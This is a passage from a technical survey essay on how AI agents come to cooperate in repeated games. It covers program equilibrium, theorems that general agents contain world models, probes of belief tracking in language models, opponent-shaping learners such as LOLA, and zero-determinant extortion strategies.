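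One of their examples has three players in a circle. Each chooses left or right and wins a point if its choice differs from the next player's. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses left half the time. Suppose player 1 drifts to choosing left 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. The learning process must bring player 1 back to 50% to find the equilibrium.

But in a slightly different game, where player 3's two prizes are unequal, the only equilibrium is 51%, 50%, 50%, so player 1 has to stay where it is. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games and doesn't know player 3's, so it has to behave the same way in both. A process that works in the second game will therefore leave player 1's drift uncorrected in the first. The same argument applies to the other two players. Hart and Mas-Colell deduce that some small disturbances must grow instead of dying out, so no smooth, uncoupled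 process without random moves can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Young's players, who could not predict one another, also did not know each other's preferences. To that extent, the result favours the intentional view that agents need to know what others want.

However, random moves can make up for the missing knowledge. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that requires players to remember only the last two rounds. If everyone made the same moves in both rounds and a player's own move was a best reply, the player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks a move at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which no one randomises, the players will eventually reach one and stay there.

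This blind search can take impractically long with many players. If ten players have two moves each and only one combination is an equilibrium, a random choice finds it once in 1,024 tries on average. Hart and Mas-Colell report that in some games the number of rounds every uncoupled process needs grows exponentially with the number of players, while regret-based rules approach correlated equilibria much faster.

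Blind search can find an equilibrium quickly when there are few agents. Suppose two drivers in Chicken each repeat their last move if it was the best reply to the other's, and otherwise toss a coin. After a crash, they reach a Nash equilibrium in two rounds on average. But in that equilibrium one driver earns 7 points a round and the other earns 2, and in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the same kind of search ends in mutual defection. Knowing each other's payoffs would help the players reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily a cooperative one.

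### Programs that read each other

Exchanging data can lead to cooperation in the one-shot dilemma even if learning from moves alone leads to defection. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers two people who each submit a program to play the game for them. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". The texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3 points. If one person submits anything else, the other's program defects and the deviator earns at most 1 point, so neither person gains by changing programs.

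Later authors call this program CliqueBot. It only compares two files, so it makes no forecast and has no representation of the other side's aims. This makes it the clearest example of cooperation through exchanged data alone.

Tennenholtz extends the result to games with any number of players. Suppose each program specifies a strategy for each player and punishes anyone whose program text differs from its own. Any combination of strategies can then be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could secure under punishment, which is 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, the programs could have the supplier always cooperate and the customer cooperate half the time, which gives the customer 4 points on average and the supplier 1.5. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Exchanging code makes a fair deal possible, but the people who submit the programs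 still have to agree on one, and the programs don't provide a way to do that.

Comparing texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. An extra space has the same effect. Negotiating programs that two companies commission separately would never pass CliqueBot's test, even if both were designed to cooperate.

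A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof within some maximum length and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program. When it meets a copy of itself, both searches might be expected to fail, because each copy must first prove that the other cooperates, which seems to require proving that the other has found a proof, and so on.

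In fact both programs cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, and leaving aside the limit on length, the argument goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program will find it and cooperate.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 itself. It can prove the statement "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
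3. By Löb's theorem, whenever such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. There is therefore a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds it and cooperates.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* proves a version of this result for programs with limited time. It also shows that many pairs of different programs will cooperate in this way if they follow a principle of fairness, so their source code doesn't have to match.

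The third kind of program simulates the other program. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes one that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. ε keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects earns 5 points against Oesterheld's with probability 0.05 and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, except that it copies a simulated move instead of the move from the last round. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Oesterheld's program is easy to implement and works against programs that are hard to interpret.

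But the two more robust designs rely on prediction. Proving that the supplier's program will cooperate with this one predicts what a particular co-player will do, and so does running its code. The source code serves as an explicit, exactly accurate world model. Löb's theorem lets these programs predict each other without an endless regress, as the reflective oracle did for the embedded agents. CliqueBot doesn't use prediction, but it cooperates only with its own copies. None of the three designs needs to represent what the other party wants.

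All three also need to see the other side's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people cannot. But companies would often refuse to share their code, since a negotiator's code and instructions could reveal the highest price it will pay. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) therefore studies partial transparency, where a program receives a probability for each program the other might be, instead of the other's code. These probabilities could come from test queries, or from knowing that both agents belong to the same model family.

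In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. They call the input to each player a belief. If it reveals nothing about the other player, the game is the ordinary one, where defection is best. One can treat this input as more exchanged data, but it describes what the other player is probably like, and on the predictive view an agent needs that information.

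### Doing what someone like me would do

LLM agents start from an enormous record of how people behave, whereas the rules so far start from nothing and learn from points or compare code. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of decisions that suits LLM agents. It builds on the work of the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who thought that people often decide by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation.

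In the theory, people answer these questions by completing patterns, much as an LLM continues a text, rather than by listing their options and comparing expected rewards. The patterns come from experience and culture, and other people's approval and disapproval keep them in place. For example, a person who jumps a queue gets angry looks, and both queueing and the looks are conventions that could differ elsewhere.

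Suppose the caterer's oven breaks on Thursday. A pattern-completing agent recognizes the situation as one where a supplier can't deliver, and its own role as that of a reliable business partner. It phones the customer to warn them and offer a replacement meal, because that is what reliable caterers do. Partners in Levesque and colleagues' sense would give the same warning because they are jointly committed, and the embedded Bayesian agent would give it if it expected to profit.

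Learned norms could explain how agents cooperate in a one-shot dilemma without seeing each other's code. If both have learned that decent business partners keep their word, both keep it, even though each would earn more by defecting. On this account, cooperation should break down when an agent takes itself to be in a situation or role where people bluff or cut corners, because the human behaviour it learned from includes those too. A counterpart could bring this about by describing the deal as a poker game. Cooperation should also be less reliable where no custom exists, as with a new kind of treaty, because the agent has to extend a pattern from cases that may be only superficially similar.

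As an account of how an agent chooses, the theory of appropriateness belongs with the learning view, even though pattern completion sounds like prediction. The agent predicts its own next action, not what will follow from it. An agent that does what a typical caterer would do has an ordinary policy, trained by reducing a loss on recorded data. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also predict their own actions, but then choose by expected reward.

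It gives the predictive view more support as an account of what the agent contains. A network that can continue the customer's side of a negotiation can usually continue the supplier's side too. If we add "I can offer 9 dollars" to the text and let the network write the reply, then do the same with 11 dollars, we get a forecast of the supplier's answer to each offer. The network therefore has an implicit world model that includes the other agent, whether or not its forecasts are accurate, but the agent may never use that model to compare offers.

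A planner and a pattern-completer should make different offers when the customary offer is not the best one. Suppose the custom is to split the difference between 9 and 11 dollars, but the supplier has to sell its food tonight and would accept 9. A planner that foresees this offers 9, while a pattern-completer that follows the custom offers 10. Even this test is not decisive, because the training data may contain many buyers who offer less when a supplier faces a deadline. The pattern-completer would then also offer 9, without comparing any forecasts.

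## Does competent behaviour already imply a world model?

A network trained on text can forecast a supplier's replies because its training data contained examples of suppliers. Richens and colleagues claim more generally that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, even if its training was purely model-free. If this also held for environments that contain other agents, the learning view would be right that nobody has to build a model into an agent, and the predictive view would be right that a competent agent has one anyway.

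### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P, and the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

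Suppose a customer's agent can offer a supplier 9 dollars as often as it likes, and the supplier accepts with probability 0.3 each time, whatever happened before. An observer can find out whether the agent knows this by giving it either-or goals:

1. The observer tells the agent to make ten offers and achieve one of two results: at most r acceptances, or more than r.
2. The agent has to show which result it is aiming for by its first action, for example by sending a greeting or not.
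3. The observer starts with r = 0, raises r by one each time, and notes when the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

When r is 2, "more than 2" has a probability of 0.62. When r is 3, "at most 3" has a probability of 0.65. The best possible agent therefore switches at 3. Only acceptance probabilities between about 0.26 and 0.35 lead to a switch there, so the observer knows the supplier's acceptance probability to within about 0.05 without seeing any offers. A less reliable agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, so the observer's estimate would be less precise.

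Each offer adds two sub-goals (making it and getting the required reply) and the first action adds one, so ten offers make a goal of depth 21. In general, the observer can estimate any transition probability with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth n | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 51 | 0.11 |
| 501 | 0.03 |

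The first limit is useless, since a guess of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5. But at great depths even a poor agent must know a lot. With δ = 0.9 and n = 501, the error is at most 0.1. Rare events are an exception. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the limit is 0.02, which is twice the probability. An agent could therefore be this competent without knowing that a supplier breaks its promises one time in a hundred.

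Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from records of random moves, and those with longer records could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

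### Agents that need no model

A second theorem covers agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. If the customer's agent only wants its next offer accepted, it has to know that 11 dollars is more likely to succeed than 9, but it will make the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. This result is consistent with the regret matchers, which judge each round on its own and don't need to predict what the other player will do.

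The first theorem doesn't cover specialists either. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation for a thousand rounds, but it can't follow an instruction to make the co-player defect exactly three times in the next ten. An agent that only has to keep one kind of contract may be equally narrow. Competence implies a model only when it extends to many different goals, including some with no commercial use.

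Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an older result, the good regulator theorem, in 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, they showed, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. People usually cite the theorem for a stronger claim, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby did call the policy a model, but it could prescribe the same action in every state. A customer that offers 11 dollars no matter what would count as a model of its supplier, though nobody could use it to predict what the supplier will do.

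### When the environment includes other agents

Whether the first theorem applies to a customer and a supplier depends on how the supplier behaves. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out the cases. If the supplier follows a fixed rule that depends only on the visible situation, the customer faces an ordinary environment whose transition probabilities include the supplier's replies. A customer that can achieve many goals there must have a model of the supplier. If the supplier has a memory, that memory becomes part of the state. A tit-for-tat supplier remembers only the customer's last move, so the customer knows what the memory contains. If the customer can't tell what the supplier remembers, the environment is only partly observable. If the supplier is learning, the transition probabilities change, so there is no fixed P to recover. Trivedi, Jaques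 and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that the probabilities change partly in response to the customer's own policy.

One could try to make the theorem apply by counting the supplier's network parameters as part of the state and treating its learning rule as a fixed law. The probabilities would then be constant again, but the customer couldn't see most of the state. The theorem also requires that every state can be reached from every other, and this condition would probably fail too. The proof relies on an agent that can return to the same situation dozens of times, but a supplier that has learned to distrust a customer may never return to its earlier state. Two countries may likewise never return to their earlier relationship after one has broken a treaty.

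Three papers from 2026 relax the conditions, though none of them deals with co-players that learn. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent sees only in part. But the goals in this proof refer to the true state, including parts the agent can't see. For example, the goal might be to bring about a week in which the supplier's costs are high, and the agent could achieve it without ever finding out that it had. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the hidden part of the state. Negotiators' goals are mostly things they can observe, such as a signed price or a delivered meal. They may need to predict what the supplier will say and do, but the theorem doesn't imply that they must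 know the costs and plans behind it.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to what the intentional view needs. Their agent faces one of several environments and has to work out which. Suppose one supplier plays tit-for-tat and another delivers good food even to customers who pay late. In a long relationship, a selfish customer does best to pay the first on time and the second late. In most weeks both deliver good food, so the latest delivery doesn't reveal which supplier it is. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible with both suppliers, its memory must differ between the two when it chooses. The two distributions of memory contents must be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), if every good policy brings the agent to this choice, the future counts almost as much as the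 present, and the agent's total loss is at most a tenth of the loss from choosing wrongly there.

If different kinds of partner call for different treatment, a competent agent has to keep track of which kind it has. But a single bit is enough for this, with 1 for "retaliates" and 0 for "doesn't". Yamin and colleagues say that such a distinction doesn't amount to a model of the transitions. A transition model can be recovered from their agent's memory only if the memory also holds enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a range of further test goals.

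In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent meets Richens and colleagues' condition at all depths. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent that decides from the present state alone will exceed that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. Where the agent does well, an observer can accurately estimate the transition from its choices. Elsewhere, any model built from its behaviour will differ from the real environment. A purchasing agent might accurately model how suppliers respond to prices but be badly wrong about how they respond to a threat to cancel.

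### What "contains a model" leaves open

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge lookup table with the right move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions without calculating anything.

The encoded model also describes only behaviour. A firm that could achieve many goals in the Cournot market would have to know how much its rival will cut output when the firm raises its own, but not whether the rival does so out of cooperation or because of high costs. Competence therefore supports the predictive view much more than the intentional one. To find out whether agents represent what others believe and want, and whether they use these representations, researchers have to look inside the networks.

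### Targets and hidden cards

There is good evidence from a single-agent setting that model-free training can produce a model that the agent uses. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, and used probes to recover the agent's planned route from its activations. Altering those activations made the agent form a different, worse plan and carry it out.

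In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues tested whether agents' networks represent one another's aims. They trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. A probe on one agent's first hidden layer predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The probe was less accurate on the agent's raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to extract.

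But when the agents always trained in the same roles, they mostly learned each other's habits. In one run, the third agent went to the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes. Matiisen and colleagues then paired it with two agents that each always went to a fixed landmark. The three agents covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when the third landmark was left free, but in only 5% and 2% when one of the other two was. For the probe results, the researchers shuffled the roles during training to prevent such habits. They didn't alter the activations, so the study doesn't show that the agents used the information the probe found.

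A network also does not always hold such information in a readable form. *SkyNet* (2026) reports that probes of a baseline card-playing agent's activations found no linear trace of the total value of the opponent's hidden cards. One version with extra outputs for predicting beliefs contained a weak trace, which accounted for about 17% of the variation.

### What language models track about other minds

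Research on language models often uses false-belief stories. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Predicting where Alice will look for it requires using her outdated belief rather than the truck's actual location.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B answers questions of this type. In a typical story, one character fills a container with beer and a second fills another with coffee. The network labels characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance and stores the labels that belong together in one place. When a question names a character and a container, the network uses their labels to look up the drink's label, then uses that label to look up the drink.

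To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a second story, where the right answer was the first drink, tea, into the model's run on the original story, where the right answer was coffee. When they copied from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories but was the first drink in the original. The copied activations must therefore have encoded something like "the first drink", and the model used this to answer. This is much stronger evidence that a model uses the information it encodes than a probe can give.

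The same machinery may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared false-belief stories with two other tasks, one about a photograph that shows a truck where it was before it moved, and one about a Python program that copies a list and then changes the original. All three tasks contain a representation that no longer matches the facts, and in the model Qwen2.5-14B largely the same attention heads (components that carry information between words) detected the mismatch. Sahin and colleagues took the difference in these heads' output between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted the answer towards the other location by 23.2 points on the network's raw score, compared with 20.9 points for the difference taken from belief stories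 and 15.6 for the one taken from code.

This is enough for the predictive view. An agent that knows a supplier is working from last month's vegetable prices can predict its offers, even if it treats the supplier's belief the same way as an old photograph. A defender of the intentional view could reply that part of understanding a belief is understanding that it can be out of date. But Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether the same heads help a model infer intentions or follow beliefs about beliefs, and they don't rule out separate mechanisms for these.

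The representations are also fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 experiments by Zhu and colleagues on two smaller models. Changing the activations that represented a character's belief changed the models' answers, even on tasks that the probe had not been trained on. But irrelevant changes in wording disturbed that representation, while the representation of the facts stayed fairly stable. Even when models can say what someone else believes, they don't always act accordingly.

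A few studies look at models that are playing games themselves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted a model's internal belief about its opponent towards a different strategy. In about 70% of trials of repeated games, the model's play moved closer to how it would play against an opponent using that strategy. This link between belief and action is real but loose, since an arbitrary shift might well have had the same effect about half the time. According to *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model's altruism and its expectation that others will be altruistic are partly separate directions in its activations. Shifting the activations along such directions changed how much money the model shared, though what it said sometimes didn't match what it chose.

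These experiments show that a representation can influence play, but not that the model relies on it. Researchers can test for reliance by removing the representation and seeing what changes. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that in a game they must also let play continue after the removal, because one changed move alters what the other player sees and does from then on.

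### Explicit or implicit

An agent that has to pursue many long-term goals among partners whose behaviour is fixed and visible will have a world model, so its designers can only choose whether to build that model as a separate part. An explicit model takes more work, but the designers can inspect it and replace the part about the supplier when the supplier changes. An implicit model develops during training without extra work, but it may fit only the partners the agent trained with, as seems to have happened with Matiisen and colleagues' agents.

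Whether agents need predictive models remains open in the two cases that matter most for bargains and treaties. A narrow agent that keeps one kind of agreement may need no model. And when co-players hide their aims and learn as they play, no theorem yet shows that a successful agent must be able to predict them. Only experiments can show whether agents without an explicit model can still learn to cooperate under those conditions.

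## Experiments on repeated dilemmas and price setting

A program that learns by trial and error could easily play tit-for-tat, which only requires remembering the other player's last move. But when two programs that learn this way play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they usually learn to defect. Since 2017, researchers have tried various ways to make them cooperate, such as giving each learner a model of its co-player or changing only the partners it trains with.

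### Why independent learners defect

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses a simple version of the dilemma to explain the problem. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b. Each player cooperates with probability p if the co-player cooperated in the previous round and q if the co-player defected. The difference p − q measures the player's reciprocity, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that ignores the co-player's moves.

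Suppose that c is 1, b is 2 and the supplier's reciprocity is 0.4. Each extra time the customer cooperates, it loses 1, and the supplier cooperates 0.4 more times on average in return, which is worth 0.8. The customer therefore learns to cooperate less. If the supplier's reciprocity were 0.6, the return would be worth 1.2, and the customer would learn to cooperate more. In general, an agent gains by cooperating if its co-player's reciprocity is above c/b, which is 0.5 here.

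If p and q start at random values, only one player in eight has a reciprocity above 0.5. Most learners therefore start with a co-player against whom defecting earns a higher payoff than cooperating. They lower both p and q, which gives the co-player even less reason to cooperate. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. The customer could have avoided this by reciprocating more, because the supplier would then have learned to cooperate. But the customer learns only to increase its payoff against the supplier's current policy.

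Wolfe and Plotkin found a way for learners to reach cooperation without foresight. They simulated 2,500 players who all played one another and adjusted their policies at the same time. When everyone learned at the same speed, everyone ended up defecting. When the speeds varied widely, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. In both cases the players first stopped forgiving, but when speeds varied, the slow learners still had much of their reciprocity at that point, which made cooperation profitable for the rest. This method depends on a large population, though. Wolfe and Plotkin cite earlier work in which two learners of this kind, facing only each other, typically failed to cooperate fully.

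### Learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed that an agent should maximise what it will earn after its co-player's next learning step. Suppose each agent has one adjustable parameter, θ₁ for the agent and θ₂ for the co-player, and that V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards. Their method, LOLA, then changes θ₁ by

δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

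where δ and η set the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The first term is the naive learner's update. The extra term multiplies two effects. One is how much the agent gains when the co-player's parameter rises. The other is how much a change in the agent's own parameter alters the co-player's next learning step.

In the catering example, θ₂ could be the supplier's readiness to cooperate and θ₁ the customer's reciprocity. The customer gains when the supplier cooperates more, and a more reciprocal customer gives the supplier more reason to learn to cooperate. Both effects are positive, so the extra term pushes the customer towards reciprocity, even if the first term favours defection.

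Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a repeated dilemma where each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. All the agents could respond to the last round, and their updates took long-run rewards into account. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners, which don't predict how the co-player will learn, averaged −1.98 points a round, close to permanent defection. Pairs of LOLA agents, which do make that prediction, averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. Remembering the last round and accounting for later rewards were therefore not enough for the naive learners to cooperate, and predicting the co-player's learning made the difference.

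LOLA gets this prediction from an explicit model that requires the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. A company would rarely have these for another company's agent. In a harder game, two agents collect coins, and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour, compared with the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

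LOLA also treats its co-player as a naive learner, even when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

Later methods need less information about the co-player. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), the agent plays a series of games against a co-player that updates its policy between games. The agent remembers the earlier games and learns from its reward over the whole series, so it can learn how its moves change the co-player's policy without knowing the co-player's parameters or learning rule.

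Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, go further and use training to find the learning rule itself. A separate network adjusts the agent's policy after each match, using only the agent's own payoffs and experience. In tournaments across several games, this method had the best average score, ahead of methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters. It still uses a partial model of the co-player, since its inputs include an estimate of how often the co-player chose each move in each situation.

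### Extortion

An agent that can influence how a co-player learns may use this to exploit the co-player. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two scores, whatever the other does. For example, with the usual payoffs, a customer can ensure that

customer's average score − 1 = 3 × (supplier's average score − 1).

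Each side's gain over mutual defection is then in a ratio of three to one. The customer only has to remember the last round and follow these probabilities:

| Last round | Customer's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Customer's gain − 3 × supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the customer cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
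| Only the supplier cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, but it also follows from the table. The third column lists changes in the customer's cooperation, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and each entry is 1/26 of the entry in the last column. In a long game, these changes must average out to zero, because the customer's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column must then average zero too, which is the relation above.

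If the supplier always defects, both sides end up with 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, the customer still defects in 4 rounds out of 11, so the customer averages 3.73 points a round and the supplier 1.91. Full cooperation is still the supplier's best response. A supplier that keeps adjusting its policy to raise its own score will apparently end up cooperating fully. This happened in every simulation that Press and Dyson ran, though they did not prove that it always will.

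Press and Dyson say that only a player with a theory of mind can do better, meaning a supplier that assumes the customer has a strategy and can change it in response to what the supplier does. Such a supplier can refuse to cooperate and accept 1 point a round for a while, hoping the customer will settle for less. This turns the dilemma into an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with little. But if the customer has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", the supplier only loses points by refusing.

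This requires less than the intentional view does, because the supplier has to predict how the customer's strategy will respond to pressure but not what the customer believes. LOLA makes this kind of prediction. An experiment also suggests that people's resistance to extortion depends on whether the other side can give way. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies, and extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the people knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

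Extortion works less well when it is common. If two players each insist on three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only if each gets 1 point. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) therefore argues that such strategies don't last in an evolving population.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Two players who are still learning can escape mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues found in 2024 that their learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when the agents started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

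Naive learners were essential to cooperation. In a group of only learning-aware agents, every agent kept defecting because none could observe how its behaviour changed a learner. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners moved the learning-aware agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against one another moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain why LOLA works despite falsely assuming that its co-player is a naive learner. A LOLA agent imagines its co-player taking a few naive learning steps, starting from the co-player's real policy. After one or two steps, the imagined co-player still closely resembles the real one, which is itself an extortioner, so the agent effectively trains against both a naive learner and an extortioner. If the agent imagines many steps, the imagined co-player no longer resembles the real one.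 The agents then try to extort each other and both do badly. Predicting further ahead made cooperation less likely here because the agents were predicting the behavior of the wrong kind of learner.

### Learning from varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, the same group (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) then dropped the separate naive learners and trained agents in 100-round dilemmas. Each player earned 1 point per round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the other player lost 1.

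Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Five random numbers defined the fixed strategy: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the moves which kind of co-player it had, and its network could take the whole game so far into account.

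Weis and colleagues compared two learning methods:

- The model-free agent used a standard method called A2C, which makes moves more likely if they lead to more reward than the agent expected.
- The model-based agent used a network that predicts both players' moves and the rewards. It first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. Before each move, it simulated the next 15 rounds for each option and shifted its choice towards the better one. It then retrained on the games it had played.

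Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners. The main results come from ten training runs with different random starting points. When Weis and colleagues trained the agents only against other learners, the agents ended up defecting. They also defected when they were told during training, at the start of each game, whether their opponent was a learner and, if not, which fixed strategy it used.

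The second result looks odd at first, because better information about the other player destroyed cooperation. Weis and colleagues explain it with a sequence of steps, and tested most of them separately:

1. *Varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game.* Against a co-player that ignores its moves, defection is best, while against one that reciprocates, cooperation may be. An agent trained only on fixed strategies learned to tell them apart within a game and change its play accordingly. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network's parameters stay the same and only its input grows.
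2. *An agent that adapts is open to extortion.* The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation the frozen agent's best response while taking the larger share for itself.
3. *Mutual extortion turns into cooperation.* Two extortioners then trained against each other. Each made the other cooperate more during the game, and training made these changes permanent.

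In the full experiment, all of this happens at once. The random strategies force every learner to stay adaptable, which lets other learners influence it. An agent that knows from the start whom it faces doesn't need to adapt, so its co-player has no adaptation to influence.

The evidence has some weaknesses. For the model-based agent, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing its first training data with games of random moves, so that test changed two things at once. The model-free agent's extortion was more irregular. In the third step, tested in five runs, some model-free pairs cooperated at first and then went back to defecting. The game also has a known last round, so perfectly rational players would defect throughout. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and their small networks evidently didn't reason back from the end, though more capable agents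 might.

### What each view can claim

The experiment supports the learning view on design. The model-free agents cooperated after their designers supplied only a memory, a reward and varied partners. The designers did not give them a model of the co-player, a rule for influencing it or a concern for its points.

Supporters of the predictive view can point out that cooperation disappeared whenever the agents didn't need to work out whom they were playing. The model-free agents must have tracked something about their co-players to respond differently to them, although the test measured their behaviour and doesn't show how they represented this information. The explicit model also seems to have made training more stable. The model-based agent, a practical approximation of the embedded agents, cooperated in this small game even though it probably had no grain of truth.

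These experiments support the intentional view the least. The agents did infer something hidden about each other, but five probabilities completely describe a fixed strategy, and none of them is a belief or a goal. The "extortion" strategy in the table above is four numbers, although its name suggests a plan. The name is still a useful description because it helps a theorist predict that the other side will give in, even if nothing in the agent corresponds to it.

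Weis and colleagues suggest that LLMs could come to cooperate in the same way, since they learn in context and are trained on very varied behaviour. But LLMs sometimes cooperate less when they can see more of the earlier rounds. *Coopshift* (2026) tested seven families of LLMs at different stages of training in seven social dilemmas, and found that post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, amplified this "memory curse". Post-trained models also reduced their cooperation more than the original text predictors did when cooperating meant giving up more of their own payoff.

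### Cooperation with an explicit theory of mind

The intentional view has better support from Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values other players' payoffs in proportion to its belief that they do the same. With one other player, it maximises

own payoff + (probability that the other is a Bayesian Reciprocator) × (the other's payoff).

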